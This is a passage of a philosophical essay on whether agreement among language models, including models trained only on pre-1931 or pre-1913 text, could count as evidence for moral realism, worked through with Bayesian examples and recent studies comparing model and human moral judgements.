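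The features and moral-property hypotheses agree in every test. To see why, let *N* stand for having natural features of the kinds that make acts wrong, and *W* for being wrong. If wrongness is a property that natural features realise, then an act has *W* if and only if it has *N*. A researcher can only give a model descriptions of acts, and any description of an act with *N* is a description of an act with *W*. A representation that tracks one therefore varies in exactly the same way as a representation that tracks the other. For any test result *E*:

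Pr(*E* | model tracks *N*) = Pr(*E* | model tracks *W*)

By Bayes' theorem, the result then leaves the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. If we began by thinking the model was three times as likely to track *N* as to track *W*, we should still think so after a thousand tests. Steering the model does not help, because supervenience rules out a pair of cases that differ only in wrongness.

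The equation holds only if the features hypothesis lists the right features, and harm and deception may not be enough. Suppose a man sincerely promises his dying brother that he will keep the brother's letters, then changes his mind after the funeral and burns them. He has neither harmed nor deceived anyone. If a model still groups this act with other wrongs, it is tracking something besides harm and deception.

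Harman's side can add broken promises to the list, along with any other kind of case that turns up. Sturgeon's side will object that a list extended to fit every case no longer predicts anything, and that a single property would explain the whole list more simply. This is Zhong's argument about what different injustices have in common, and it concerns simplicity rather than what we should expect to observe.

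A successful model might help Harman's side a little. If it correctly sorts new acts into wrong and not wrong using descriptions that contain no moral words, its weights give a procedure for finding wrong acts without moral terms. The procedure may be billions of numbers long, but it would show that the natural features behind wrongness are not too varied to group without moral concepts.

Reductive naturalists don't need to separate the two hypotheses. If wrongness is identical to *N*, then evidence that a model tracks *N* is evidence that it tracks wrongness. But the claim that they are identical has to come from a moral theory, because we cannot establish it by examining the model.

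### Can a model be more correct than its data?

A realist might look for a model that gets moral questions right where its training data got them wrong, but the usage hypothesis also predicts some corrections of this kind. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 descriptions of acts that people have labelled right or wrong, then flips 20% of the labels at random. A model trained on the damaged labels may match the original ones much more than 80% of the time, because a pattern that fits most of the labels is easier to learn than 2,000 unconnected exceptions. The model is then more accurate than its training labels only in the sense that it agrees better with what people originally said.

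The realist needs a case where the writers of the training text were mistaken. Suppose every writer in a corpus approves of slavery, but a model trained on it classifies slavery as wrong. We can count this as a success only if we already hold that slavery is wrong. If photographs of cats were mislabelled as dogs, we could check by looking at them again, but when we look again at a plantation, we see the suffering and then rely on our own moral response to it.

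Sturgeon would let us rely on that response as part of a reasonable moral outlook. Slavery is wrong on any such outlook, so on his view we can say that the model is right about slavery and its authors were wrong.

Harman can accept that *if* slavery is wrong, the model classified it correctly. But the model's score can't give him a reason to believe that slavery is wrong, because we used that belief to calculate the score.

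Even if we grant the moral assumption, a model's correct answer may have nothing to do with wrongness. A model that classified all work as wrong would be right about slavery. A correct answer about slavery is not much evidence unless the model also classifies apprenticeships and paid farm work as acceptable.

Ordinary evaluations rely on similar assumptions. According to Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers scored models against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts, and only 10 assessed whether a model's verdict was within reasonable bounds. They object that there is often no single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. A realist can reply that reasonable people also disagree about questions that do have an answer. But a high score against crowd workers measures only agreement with them, so nobody can learn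 the correct answer from it.

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* proposes criteria for recognising a genuine moral pattern without a list of correct answers to check it against. The pattern should appear in different cultures, be internally consistent, extend to new cases and stay stable over time. A widely shared prejudice could meet all of these criteria. The view that women should obey their husbands appears in many cultures and lasted for centuries, while general opposition to slavery is recent. A model that favoured stable patterns might well keep the view about wives and drop the opposition to slavery.

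The informed-response hypothesis is easier to test because its standard is what informed people would think. Suppose 30% of tenants disapprove of sleep credits when they sign the lease, and 80% disapprove after three months of broken sleep. If a model trained only on the first opinions labelled the scheme wrong, its answer would match informed opinion better than its training data did. A survey could establish this without anyone deciding whether sleep credits are wrong. Someone who thinks wrongness consists in the disapproval of informed people could then say that the model had tracked a moral fact, but the survey could not show that this theory of wrongness is true.

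### Models that have read only old text

To train a model on the views of people who approved of slavery, researchers need text from the period. Asking a modern model to write like someone from the past isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested this approach with leading models and found the results unconvincing. With some models, up to 20% of the passages contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. The paper concludes that only training a model from scratch on period text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

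Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They filtered out library stamps, catalogue notes and web addresses, which bring modern material into such a corpus. Modern material can also reach the model later, when developers use modern sample answers to teach it to answer questions. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues built their sample answers from the vocabulary of the old documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

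They then measured how surprising descriptions of historical events were to each model. Historical models showed more surprise at events after their cutoff, while a modern Llama model's surprise changed little across the centuries.

Filtering does not always work. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a larger model, as trained only on text published before 1931, but Luo and colleagues report that it can name the president of the United States in 1936. Later moral opinions could have entered its training data in the same way.

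Even a clean corpus ending in 1913 would be a poor test of the slavery case. Luo and colleagues used mostly nineteenth-century text, including parliamentary debates, and Britain and the United States abolished slavery in that century. A model could therefore learn to condemn slavery from the abolitionists. To prevent this, researchers would have to remove abolitionist arguments from the corpus, which is difficult because defenders of slavery quoted those arguments to answer them.

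If a model trained on a successfully purged corpus still condemned slavery, it might have generalised from what the remaining authors said about other acts. Many people who defended slavery thought it wicked to kidnap a free man or take a child from a white mother. A model might learn what those acts have in common and find the same features in slavery. This result would count against a simple version of the usage hypothesis, but the features and moral-property hypotheses would explain it equally well.

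### Ten disagreements out of twelve

The most direct evidence about historical models and morality comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which compared talkie with GPT-5.5. The study was mainly about how talking to a historical model changes people's view of the past, but the researchers first had to find out how the two models answered moral questions.

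The researchers turned questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Each model completed the sentence with a verdict and then gave a reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times per sentence to find each model's usual verdict. The twelve topics included contraception, the death penalty, same-sex relations and women in high political office. The models took opposite sides on ten of them. For marriage between people of different races, talkie's verdict was "unsuccessful", because racial differences are supposedly "hostile to harmony in marriage".

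The usage hypothesis predicts this, since the two corpora contain different opinions. The result is harder to explain on the other hypotheses. If talkie's verdicts track harm, the only obvious harm involved in these marriages is what hostile neighbours did to the couples. A realist can reply that talkie had poor evidence, because publishers before 1931 rarely printed what such couples said about their own lives. That may be true, but the realist then concedes that a model can be trained on 260 billion tokens of human writing and still fail to track wrongness on this subject.

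The figure of ten out of twelve exaggerates how much the models differ in general, because the researchers wanted contested topics. They took four of the twelve from a list that favoured questions on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one. The two models would presumably have agreed more often on a list that included murder and theft.

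The models also differ in size and in how developers trained them. talkie-lm's release page, *talkie 13b*, lists a modern twin of talkie with the same design and amount of training computation, which would make a fairer comparison. Yakura and colleagues did not use the twin, and none of their twelve questions was about slavery, so their study does not show how two otherwise similar models would judge slavery after training on text from different centuries.

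They checked talkie's verdicts against the oldest available polls, and the verdicts matched the majority on five of eight questions. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. The check is weak because the polls date from after talkie's cutoff, some by decades. Still, it is a reminder that the usage hypothesis is about people whose writing survived. Many people in 1930 published nothing, and talkie could not learn their opinions.

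A second example is *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. The paper treats such output as evidence that the models learned what people of the time wrote.

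The example shows that a model can learn a serious moral error from its corpus. It does not show how often the models express prejudice, because the prompt specified this subject, and a neutral opening produced a birth notice instead.

None of these studies tests models trained on separate corpora. Much of talkie's training text is part of the culture that also shaped GPT-5.5's training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model for Classical Chinese with a historical knowledge cutoff, which researchers could compare with an English model with a similar cutoff. The two corpora would not be fully independent, because traders and missionaries had carried ideas between China and Europe for centuries. But the corpora would still have far less in common than the training data of two current chatbots.

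### What agreement is worth

According to the convergence argument, if such models did agree, the best explanation would be that they had detected the same thing. Similarly, when two surveyors using separate instruments report the same height for a mountain, we conclude that they measured the mountain. But their agreement adds no evidence about the height if one copied the other's notebook.

We can put the difference in numbers. Suppose we give a probability of 0.5 to the idea that two models track something about the acts they judge, and 0.5 to the idea that they merely repeat their corpora. If they track the same thing, let the probability that they agree be 0.9. If they merely repeat a corpus they share, they will probably agree anyway, so let that probability be 0.85. Then, once we find that they agree:

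Pr(tracking | agreement) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

Agreement has raised the probability of tracking by about one percentage point. Now suppose the corpora are independent, so that models which merely repeat them have only a 0.2 chance of agreeing:

Pr(tracking | agreement) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

The models give the same answers in both cases. The second result is much stronger evidence because we would have less reason to expect it if the models were only repeating what they had read.

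The figure of 0.2 may be too low even for a Chinese and an English corpus. If Street is right about natural selection, even writers who had never heard of each other would agree on a good deal. If the figure should be 0.7 instead, the probability of tracking rises only to 0.56.

"Tracking" also covers more than one hypothesis. Suppose we split the initial 0.5 equally between the features and moral-property hypotheses. With independent corpora and the original 0.2, each rises from 0.25 to about 0.41. The result therefore supports the view that both models have learned to recognise harm as much as it supports realism.

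### Do models agree, and for the same reasons as people?

Current models agree with one another, and with people, on many ordinary moral questions. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave models and people the same 500 short moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human annotators on 88% or 89% of the questions. On average, pairs of these models agreed about 91% of the time, and pairs of people about 88%.

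For some of the questions, people and models also chose their reasons from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number of different reasons they chose between them. If one judge picks harm and honesty, and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third.

| Reasons given about | People with people | Leading models with each other | People with models |
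|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

People and models often reach the same verdict on different moral grounds, as Machidon and colleagues conclude, but people hardly agree with one another about the grounds either. People's grounds overlap only a little less with the models' than with other people's.

In one case, someone asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no, because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

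If the models reject the driver's excuse because stealing cars is bad, their agreement with people is weak evidence that they understand what makes an excuse poor, since they could reach the right verdict without that understanding. A realist can reply that the driver's answer is open to both objections, so the people and the models may each have noticed something real.

The high overlap among the leading models' reasons is harder to reconcile with the convergence argument. If people and models were all responding to whatever makes acts wrong, we might expect a model's reasons to resemble a person's about as much as they resemble another model's. Instead, they resemble another model's more, which similar training would explain. But people's answers also vary more, which lowers their overlap with everyone, and the reason a model picks from a list may not be what led it to its verdict. The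 study also had only five human annotators, all from a broadly similar Central European background.

Models agree less when they rate how bad different wrongs are. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models ranked the kinds of wrong roughly as people did, but on average they were harsher about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

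Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and for almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the American public's. A realist could say that the more capable models are moving away from popular moral errors, much as Huemer thinks people did when they turned against slavery. But this assumes that the public overrates loyalty, another moral claim that Sturgeon would let the realist assume and Harman would not.

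A simpler explanation is that companies train their models to avoid cruel and unfair answers, and may do this more thoroughly with their best models. Kirgis thinks the grouping by company fits such an explanation, but he could not tell which stage of training produced the differences. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ.

The important question for the convergence argument is whether different companies' models get closer to one another as they improve. Kirgis measured the models' distance from the public, which could grow whether or not the models were getting closer to one another.

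### Agreement without reasoning

Some realists apply the convergence argument to people. Michael Smith thinks that moral argument has tended to bring people into agreement over time, and that they agree because they have been discovering moral truths. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan grants that moral views have become more alike but asks what else might have caused this. He calls a cause "arational" if it changes people's opinions by means other than good reasoning.

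People sometimes agree because a gifted speaker has persuaded them with a bad argument, or because they are afraid of being the only one to disagree. In a 1936 experiment, M. A. Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it seemed to move. People at first reported very different movements, but their reports became more alike when they had to give them in front of a group. Their agreement was not evidence that they were seeing the light more accurately.

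Rulers can also produce agreement. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and later generations grew up with the new norms. Some norms may also spread because they suit feelings most people have. Hassan uses this idea to answer Huemer, who says that fear and political pressure cannot explain why so many countries changed their views in the same direction. If people everywhere dislike being dominated, norms of equality could spread widely without anyone discovering that equality is right.

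Hassan says that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the argument for realism. This seems too strong, because an alternative has to be about as good as the realist's explanation to undermine it. In the kitchen example, a burglar could have stopped to eat, but a housemate's snack was still the better explanation. Hassan's claim that realists need historical evidence that people changed their minds because of good arguments is more plausible. Critics need the same sort of evidence that fear, pressure or shared feeling changed people's minds.

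He also rejects Huemer's complaint that anti-realists can't have it both ways, treating moral disagreement as evidence against realism while denying that agreement is evidence for it. Here probability theory partly supports each of them. If disagreement would lower the probability of a hypothesis, agreement must raise it, so Huemer is right in principle. But the two effects can be very different in size. With a shared corpus, agreement raised the probability of tracking from 0.50 to only 0.51. If the same models had disagreed, it would have fallen to 0.40:

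Pr(tracking | disagreement) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.40

Hassan limits his argument to the moral views of ordinary people and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be stronger evidence. Language models learn from both groups, but their later training on raters' preferences is closer to social pressure than to argument, since it rewards a model for giving the preferred answer whether or not its training included a good reason for it. Developers also sometimes train one model on another's output, so agreement between those two models is not independent evidence.

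Unlike historians, researchers can remove a suspected cause of agreement and see whether the models still agree. For example, they can compare two models before preference training, or train new ones without text written by other models. If the models still agreed after learning from separate corpora, neither preference training nor copying could explain the agreement. Shared human feelings still could, since people would have written both corpora.
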